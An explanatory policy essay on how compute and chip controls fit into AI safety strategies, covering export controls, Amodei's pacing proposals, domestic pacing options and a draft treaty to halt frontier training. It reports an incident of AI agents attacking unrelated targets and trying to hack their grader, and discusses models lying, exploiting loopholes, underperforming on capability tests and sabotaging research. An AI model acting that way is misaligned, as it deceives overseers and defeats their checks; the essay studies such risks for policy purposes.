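# The place of compute governance in theories of change for AI safety

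## What compute control is meant to do for AI safety

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that works through hardware. The most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, so a government that can decide who buys those chips, where they are kept or what their owners run on them has some control over AI. Governments already use this control in limited ways. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several countries subsidise computing for universities and start-ups. Many people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or systems that pursue goals nobody intended, want to go much further, and a large share of their plans depends on controlling chips.

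The main reason to control compute is that interventions after a model has been developed are weak. Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A finished AI model is a file that is easy to copy, and running one copy takes few machines, so they point out that regulators cannot expect to find every copy. Thieves can also steal a model that its developer never meant to release. Some harms continue without the model, as when someone uses it to design a pathogen and then shares the design. Rules about use would therefore not be enough to address the gravest risks, and regulators also need a way to govern development. The paper has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI when it appeared. It recommends no single policy, and they say they disagree about which of its measures would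 be desirable.

### Terms and orders of magnitude

*Compute* means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. *Compute control* means any rule or mechanism that limits, directs or monitors access to AI chips or their use. Analysts often count compute in *H100-equivalents*, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit arithmetic operations per second. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is crude because it relies on specifications on paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, a total that had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

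A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The largest publicly known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At its theoretical peak, an H100 chip can perform roughly 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so one chip would need about 8,000 years for that run. A data center with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need two days at that peak, and perhaps a week at the efficiency real training runs reach.

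*Training* creates or improves a model, and *inference* is running a finished one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and the combined total for research and training. A rule that covers only training would therefore not apply to about half of OpenAI's compute.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, a review or a ban applies. The best-known figure is 10²⁶ operations, from a US executive order of October 2023 that President Trump has since revoked. No publicly known model had reached that figure in February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues published their paper, but Grok 4's training run later used five times as many operations.

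### Why chips, and who has them

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make chips a good target for governance. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up their performance. And their supply chain is concentrated in a few firms. Data and ideas are much harder to control. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips remain highly concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the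 chips that China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share below 5%. The 86 sites that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, and the next four are also in the United States.

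These shares can make control look easier than it is, because a small share of the world's chips may keep a country behind the current frontier but still let it reach the previous one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese site with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, some 5.5% of Colossus 2. At theoretical peak speed, that site could match the total operations of the Grok 4 training run in about five weeks. At realistic efficiency, it would take several months. The stock of chips also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

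Five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. That is a little over a third of the world total of around 17 million, so an agreement that bound only these companies would leave out most AI chips. Cloud providers own many of the chips, which helps a regulator because there are few such firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

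### Four jobs for compute control

Sastry and colleagues sort their measures by whether they would let a government see who is building what, steer resources, or enforce rules. Safety plans start instead from what the measures are for, and there are four basic purposes.

**Buying time.** One aim of compute control is to slow the whole field so that safety research, security and public institutions can catch up. This could be done through a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most new cutting-edge chips at market price and release them at a pace they chose. Sastry and colleagues imagine a review every six months. If the reserve's managers judged progress too fast, buyers would get half their order, and the reserve would keep the other half for at least six more months. It could rent those chips out for less risky work in the meantime. The drawbacks are large. Chips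 would cost more, those in the reserve would lose value as newer ones appeared, and a few officials would hold sweeping power over an industry. The reserve would also not affect chips already in service, so it could slow progress but not stop it. If one country did this alone, its rivals might not follow.

**Making a halt enforceable.** A *halt* is a stop to training or research that advances frontier capabilities, though existing models may still run. A conditional halt begins only when an agreed warning sign appears. Either kind is fragile because each developer gains by continuing while the others stop. Sastry and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" that could help: modified chips would begin a large training run only after every designated party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, so one refusal would block the run. Nuclear weapons use a similar mechanism, the permissive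 action link, which requires several authorised people to unlock a weapon. The idea is speculative for AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues reserve it for extreme scenarios. A veto can block useful work as easily as dangerous work, and the parties would need to know enough about a training run to judge it, which might expose trade secrets.

**Verifying international agreements.** Verification lets one party check that another is keeping its word. A basic measure is an international registry of who holds each AI chip and where. Nearly all leading chips come from one company's factories, so registrars could record chips there and look for any that later went missing. A registry would not show what the chips were doing, so inspectors would need other evidence. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that cloud operators can already see some of this evidence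 without reading their customers' data. Clusters that serve a finished model need constant internet traffic, while clusters that train one usually read data stored on site. This evidence would help with an honest operator, but one determined to cheat could presumably fake the traffic.

**Differential slowing** means slowing some developers, countries or uses of AI more than others. The American export controls are the leading example in force. A gentler measure is to steer compute towards defence, for instance by subsidising inference for people who protect computer networks. Sastry and colleagues like this approach because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, so dangerous capabilities will eventually run on machines that are impractical to control. They suggest that larger, more governable machines could help to build defences before then.

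The goals of compute control can conflict. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that export controls give the target country a stronger reason to make its own chips. If the country succeeds, a registry that tracks chips from TSMC's factories will miss the ones made domestically, and a later agreement will be harder to verify.

### From chips to lower risk

A *theory of change* is the causal chain by which someone expects an action to produce a result, together with the assumptions that each step needs. For compute control the chain has four links:

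1. A control changes who has compute.
2. That changes when AI capabilities arrive, and who has them.
3. Someone uses the time or leverage gained.
4. Risk falls.

Restricting chip exports to delay a rival country by a year can fail to improve safety in several ways. Smugglers may replace the missing chips, so that there is no delay. If chips do run short, the rival's engineers may compensate with better methods and cut the delay to a few weeks. Even if the delay lasts the full year, the leading country's companies may keep training larger models as fast as before, so that dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date and only the rival's copy comes later. If the leader instead slows down and devotes the whole year to safety research, the research may fail, or the danger may come from something the control never covered, such as a small specialised model. Heim and colleagues give the example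 of AlphaFold 2, a harmless system that predicted the shapes of proteins better than any human could. Its training took less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed.

Every link must hold for the chain to work, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds about 41% of the time. If one link's chance drops to one in ten, the figure falls to about 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why people who agree about the power of chips still disagree about strategy, since they doubt different links. The restriction also leads early on to lost sales, retaliation and the rival's push for its own chip industry, whether or not anyone makes good use of the year. If a later link then fails, the world can end up worse off than it would have been without the controls.

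### The competing strategies and the open questions

One group of strategists wants the United States and its allies to hold a lead in chips and use part of that lead to slow down when the risks are highest. Another wants governments to halt frontier training by treaty. A third wants the United States and China to continue AI development at a pace they both agree to and can both verify. Advocates of deterrence expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Others would now build the means to halt development and decide later whether to use them. Some strategies give compute control only a small role.

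They divide on questions of fact and of political judgment:

- Would companies or governments that held a lead really spend it on safety?
- Do export controls on chips lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it?
- Could inspectors find hidden chips and forbidden training runs?
- Could a government shut down dangerous AI workloads in an emergency?
- What have laws triggered by training compute achieved since 2023?
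- How long will control of chips last if AI needs less compute each year for the same result, and if AI systems speed up AI research?
- How much of each strategy would be left if that control stopped working?

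## Holding a lead in chips and using it to slow down

Advocates of this strategy want the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China in AI, mainly by denying it chips, and then to give up part of that lead by slowing down when the technology becomes most dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on *alignment*, making AI systems do what their developers intend, but that a country only a couple of months ahead would have no time to spare. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. His essay *The Adolescence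 of Technology* (January 2026) again argued for withholding chips, to give democracies a buffer of a few years in which to build AI more carefully.

### Amodei's pacing proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still called for measures milder than a slowdown. He wanted mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and a government power to block unsafe releases, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries.

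The following month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention chips.

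By September Amodei wanted to slow development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

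His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already host government supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
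3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

People who propose slowing AI have long had to explain how the extra time would be used. Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants the technology used.

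As part of the plan, Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry condemned the essay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training, internal use or public release. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before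 using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. For pacing, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would not let compliance shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also backs three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

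Some of the criticism is about who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Voluntary pacing would not meet this objection, but legislation partly would, because it would give a public agency the power to stop a model.

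### The argument in four premises

The case depends on four premises: that compute largely decides who leads in AI, that export controls preserve the lead, that a lead makes it possible to slow down, and that the time gained reduces risk.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the fullest defence of the premise about compute. China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, so Anthropic concludes that a shortage of chips is what holds it back. It also expects an advantage in compute to compound, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. As AI systems do more of the research, the side with more chips can also run more automated researchers. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US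 Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the most significant *controllable* factor in whether China catches up.

The present gap in capability casts some doubt on this premise. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet Anthropic puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. It attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia, and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Closing these channels should widen the lead a good deal if that explanation is right, but by less if Chinese developers are simply good at getting results from fewer chips.

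Anthropic estimates that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls on chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never going to keep a company like DeepSeek from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but that they could keep it from getting a million, because purchases on that scale cost tens of billions of dollars and are hard to hide. He also conceded that China's chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. The strategy therefore requires the controls to work for only a few years, as long as those years include the critical period.

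The third premise is about incentives. If two countries are level in AI, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and any politician who proposes a safety law will hear that it would let China win. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this objection is "absolutely correct" as things stand. A country can build a lead by speeding itself up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses some of the time the lead was supposed to provide. Export controls widen the gap without using up that time, which is their main attraction for people who worry about both safety and China.

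A national lead is not enough to make any particular company slow down. A developer that is two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of another American developer. In the same interview, Amodei answered that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. So the strategy needs domestic regulation as much as it needs export controls.

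Even people who want to slow down disagree about whether extra time reduces risk. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he ought to stop. The comparison is fair if going slower does not help developers see the danger. Amodei is betting that it does help, because current models provide evidence about how later ones might fail. The value of a short slowdown depends heavily on how much evidence they provide, which is an open scientific question.

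### How the United States could slow its own companies

Amodei's essays leave open much of how a slowdown would work inside a company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, is more specific. Its proposals are tentative because the group wrote them in about a week after the employees' letter appeared. The group would prefer an international agreement, but it believes the US government could impose some form of pacing now, with almost no preparation. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. Their median estimates for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

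There are four options: a temporary pause, floors on how companies spend their compute, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a cap on assessed risk. The group would begin with the pause because it is the simplest, later adopt either the floors or the ban, and adopt the risk cap last.

**A temporary pause** would stop companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Any chips they could not use that way would sit idle. Companies could prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data, and engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. But companies could not train a new frontier model, which makes this the easiest option to police. The group sees it as a stopgap.

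**Compute floors** would allow some training to resume. Each frontier company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that used half its compute for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, would have to cut its capabilities work by up to a factor of ten.

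Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check what the compute was used for. If the penalties were harsh enough, protected whistleblowers might suffice. A company could cheat by having a friendly outside firm use its model to generate training data and send the data back, or by training on records of its customers' sessions. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers produce.

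Safety research is harder to audit because much of it also makes models more capable, and the company understands its own experiments far better than a regulator does. The group proposes that auditors check whether the research has been published, so that they would not need to judge each project's purpose. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But publication could make the research less useful, because companies might keep their best code and methods out of any experiment they had to publish. The group suggests starting with a floor of 5%, allowing auditors to approve some redactions, and rising to 25% only if the arrangement seems to produce real safety progress without too much capabilities progress.

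These floors are a form of differential slowing. They restrict work on more capable models while existing products stay on sale and safety research gets a guaranteed share of the chips. Companies keep most of their revenue, which should make the rule easier to accept than one that idles data centers. The floors also cover a company's use of thousands of AI agents to do its own research. A limit on training would miss this because running the agents is technically inference, but it does not count as serving an outside customer under the floors.

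One limitation is that the amount of compute in a fixed share grows with the total. If a company's holdings grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock, then about two years after a tenfold cut it would have as much compute for capabilities research as before. It would still have far less than without the rule, but regulators would need to keep raising the floors to hold down the pace of that research.

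In modeling the 70% and 25% floors, the group assumed that they begin when AI has automated software engineering, and that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. A fixed share adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger systems could help with alignment research. It therefore suggests that regulators measure frontier capabilities directly, perhaps with a combined benchmark score, and adjust the floors over time. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks to see what it can really do, and by using AI to search the company's records for evidence.

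A rule on older models would let companies use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI is improving slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so the rule would barely slow research. The delay would be large if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, because the older model would be much worse. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen therefore have little reason to object. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. The public would get to use new models before the companies' own researchers could use them in AI research.

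Enforcement would depend on auditors deciding which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

Amodei's waiting period works the same way but is much shorter. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The ranges around these medians are wide, and the projection generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Using the same model, Lifland projects that keeping this version throughout the period would cause delays of about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively.

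**A cap on assessed risk** would limit the danger directly. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to keep its average below a limit. Companies could lower their assessed risk by using safer but less efficient designs or closer monitoring, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

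The AI Futures Project illustrates this with assumed numbers. It supposes that at full speed AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap on risk, that chance might fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. For three frontier companies, the group translates this into an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies each running an independent 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%, so the cap would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of the transition and the difficulty of alignment, and it points out that US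 aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk cap would be the easiest option to corrupt. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors apply to everyone equally, and a breach is easier to prove. In August the AI Futures Project still called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal regime. By December Lifland argued against this kind of pacing for the time being and favoured caps on the compute companies use for AI research. Amodei's preference for blocking models that lack matching safeguards is closer to the group's earlier approach.

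### Would China overtake?

The AI Futures Project argues that domestic rules slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, even though the rules would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Chinese companies learn a great deal by distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American models and algorithms were worse, there would be less to copy or steal. The group puts the present American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

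American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. A company that slowed its research while rapidly improving its security could end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most than if it had raced. China might also choose to regulate AI for its own reasons. If it did not, and was about to pull ahead, the United States could speed up again.

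All this makes a temporary slowdown look less reckless than it first appears, but the group thinks slowing down domestically can gain at most a year or so. In its own example, cutting the chance of takeover from 75% to 40% would be an enormous improvement but would still leave an appalling risk. International agreements might gain years or even decades, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. He would settle for slowing down within the American lead only if negotiations failed.

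The argument about copying also fits poorly with the plan to tighten every restriction on China. If Washington stopped distillation and theft, China's progress would depend more on its own chips and researchers, and an American slowdown would do less to hold it back. The lead would be longer, but each month of slowing would use up closer to a full month of it. Publishing safety research creates another leak, because any capabilities insight that American companies had to publish would also be available in China. The AI Futures Project recognises this problem for AI research in general, and so limits its domestic publication rule to safety work.

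If export controls stopped working, many of the domestic measures would still work. Auditors could still check how American companies used their compute, and the rule on older models does not require counting chips. But the United States would have much less time to slow down. Its lead would then depend on money, skill and the security of its models, and the objection that Amodei called correct would be harder to answer.

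## Halting frontier training by international agreement

Slowing down within a national lead would gain a year or so at best. Advocates of a halt think that making superintelligent AI safe could take decades, so they conclude that no lead is long enough and that nobody should build such a system until there is a safe way to do it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted a treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

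### Why stop instead of slowing down

An AI model's goals come from training, which automatically adjusts billions or trillions of numbers. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, even though developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligent system with similar faults to disempower humanity permanently and probably kill everyone, which would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

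They estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but other countries carried on, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the halt would have to cover the whole world.

Scher and colleagues do not think readers need to share their pessimism. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They argue that no other industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone. A risk that large is a good reason to look for drastic measures, but a halt is the right one only if it would remove much of the risk, which depends on whether it can last long enough.

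Several AI companies hope that AI systems will do most of the safety research, in which case a short pause might be enough. MIRI replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build or trust. Amodei, however, thinks current models already provide useful evidence. If he is right, researchers could learn a lot from these models during a halt, and the halt could be shorter.

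Governments that wait for clearer signs of danger may act too late, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous capability, and once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that they would then also have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden work or by checking that chips run only approved models. MIRI's draft mostly avoids this problem because it assumes that running existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption was reasonable in August 2025, but it is much weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A treaty signed today would therefore probably have to restrict some uses of existing models from the start.

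### What the draft treaty would restrict

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would run the system from day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

- Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with room for approved exceptions such as medical technology.
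- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.
- Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

These limits are low. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the largest permitted run. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its cheap training, used about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because they expect training methods to have improved by the time a treaty takes effect.

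Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. By MIRI's estimate, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips, but would still own them and could use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days under the treaty to find and declare every covered cluster. That deadline looks optimistic, since the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years, according to an appendix to the same document.

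Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. The Executive Council could cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips.

People could keep using existing AI services. This is a large concession, because shutting down all AI chips would be easier to police. The concession relies on inspectors being able to tell inference from training. Where they could not, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

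Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, any member could take "protective actions" against a country or group that was trying to build superintelligence, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. These provisions would also apply to countries that never signed. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

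The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, because a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every Executive Council member. The council also needs consensus to find that a country has broken the treaty. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore rest on their own intelligence agencies and on the threat of unilateral action.

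### Why research has to stop as well

A limit on training compute does not freeze AI capabilities, because methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the treaty would permit it. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

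Chip controls would restrict only some of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. The other half of the innovations needed more computing power, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a shortage of chips would still slow research.

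The draft therefore restricts research on better general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, could continue. MIRI counts roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, a small enough group to make the ban more practical than it sounds. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls this speculative. His estimate also assumes that the researchers are people, and AI systems that can do the research are easy to copy and much harder to find.

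### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a party that left or cheated on an agreement would need to reach a forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that others would have time to respond.

A government that hid 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. This assumes each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. MIRI assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and better use of the chips, which would cut the time to about 117 days.

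With the slower figure, the time depends on the number of chips and on progress in training methods as follows:

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to match that model after two years of threefold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 20 days | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 32 days |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 320 days |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 9 years |

Cutting the number of hidden chips by a factor of ten makes the run take ten times as long, which offsets about two years of progress in methods. Chip limits and research limits therefore support each other. If inspectors can find every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cheater with one site below that size cannot finish this run in any useful time unless research continues. These figures cover only the final training run. Preparation would add time, but a cheater that started from an existing frontier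 model could need much less time overall.

Instead of cheating in secret, a government could expel the inspectors and seize its own monitored data centers. One site the size of Colossus 2 could then finish the run in 20 days, leaving very little time for sanctions or negotiation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting AI chips exist shortens breakout time. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more, but the world would lose everything those chips are used for. As less drastic safeguards, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, and moving data centers to third countries.

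Breakout time also shrinks if chips accumulate during the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind, with compute doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen capability. After two years of compliance by both sides, it would need only 5.74 months. Each side then has less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both figures depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a strong reason to cap chip production during a halt, as MIRI proposes.

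If control of chips failed completely, the halt would depend on the research ban and the threat of force. Those might restrain companies, which need investors and employ well-known researchers, but they would do much less to restrain a government with a secret project. A halt has to hold against every country, perhaps for decades, so it depends on compute control even more than a plan in which the leader slows down while staying ahead.

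### Two softer designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let frontier training continue unless a model was found to pose an unacceptable risk. Earlier proposals for international rules set their first compute thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but this treaty would leave the threshold to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Developers above the threshold would have to accept audits of their security, their management, and their models during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

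This requires much less of governments at the outset, so it may be easier to agree on. But it relies on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One provision requires the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which would stop many models today, while the next requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which might stop very few.

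The treaty's trigger is also narrower than MIRI's aims. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield and Barten work, says it designed the treaty for loss of control and left out problems such as mass unemployment. MIRI wants a halt to give governments time to address those problems as well. A pause that began only after a warning would also start with more capable models and more chips in use, which would shorten breakout time.

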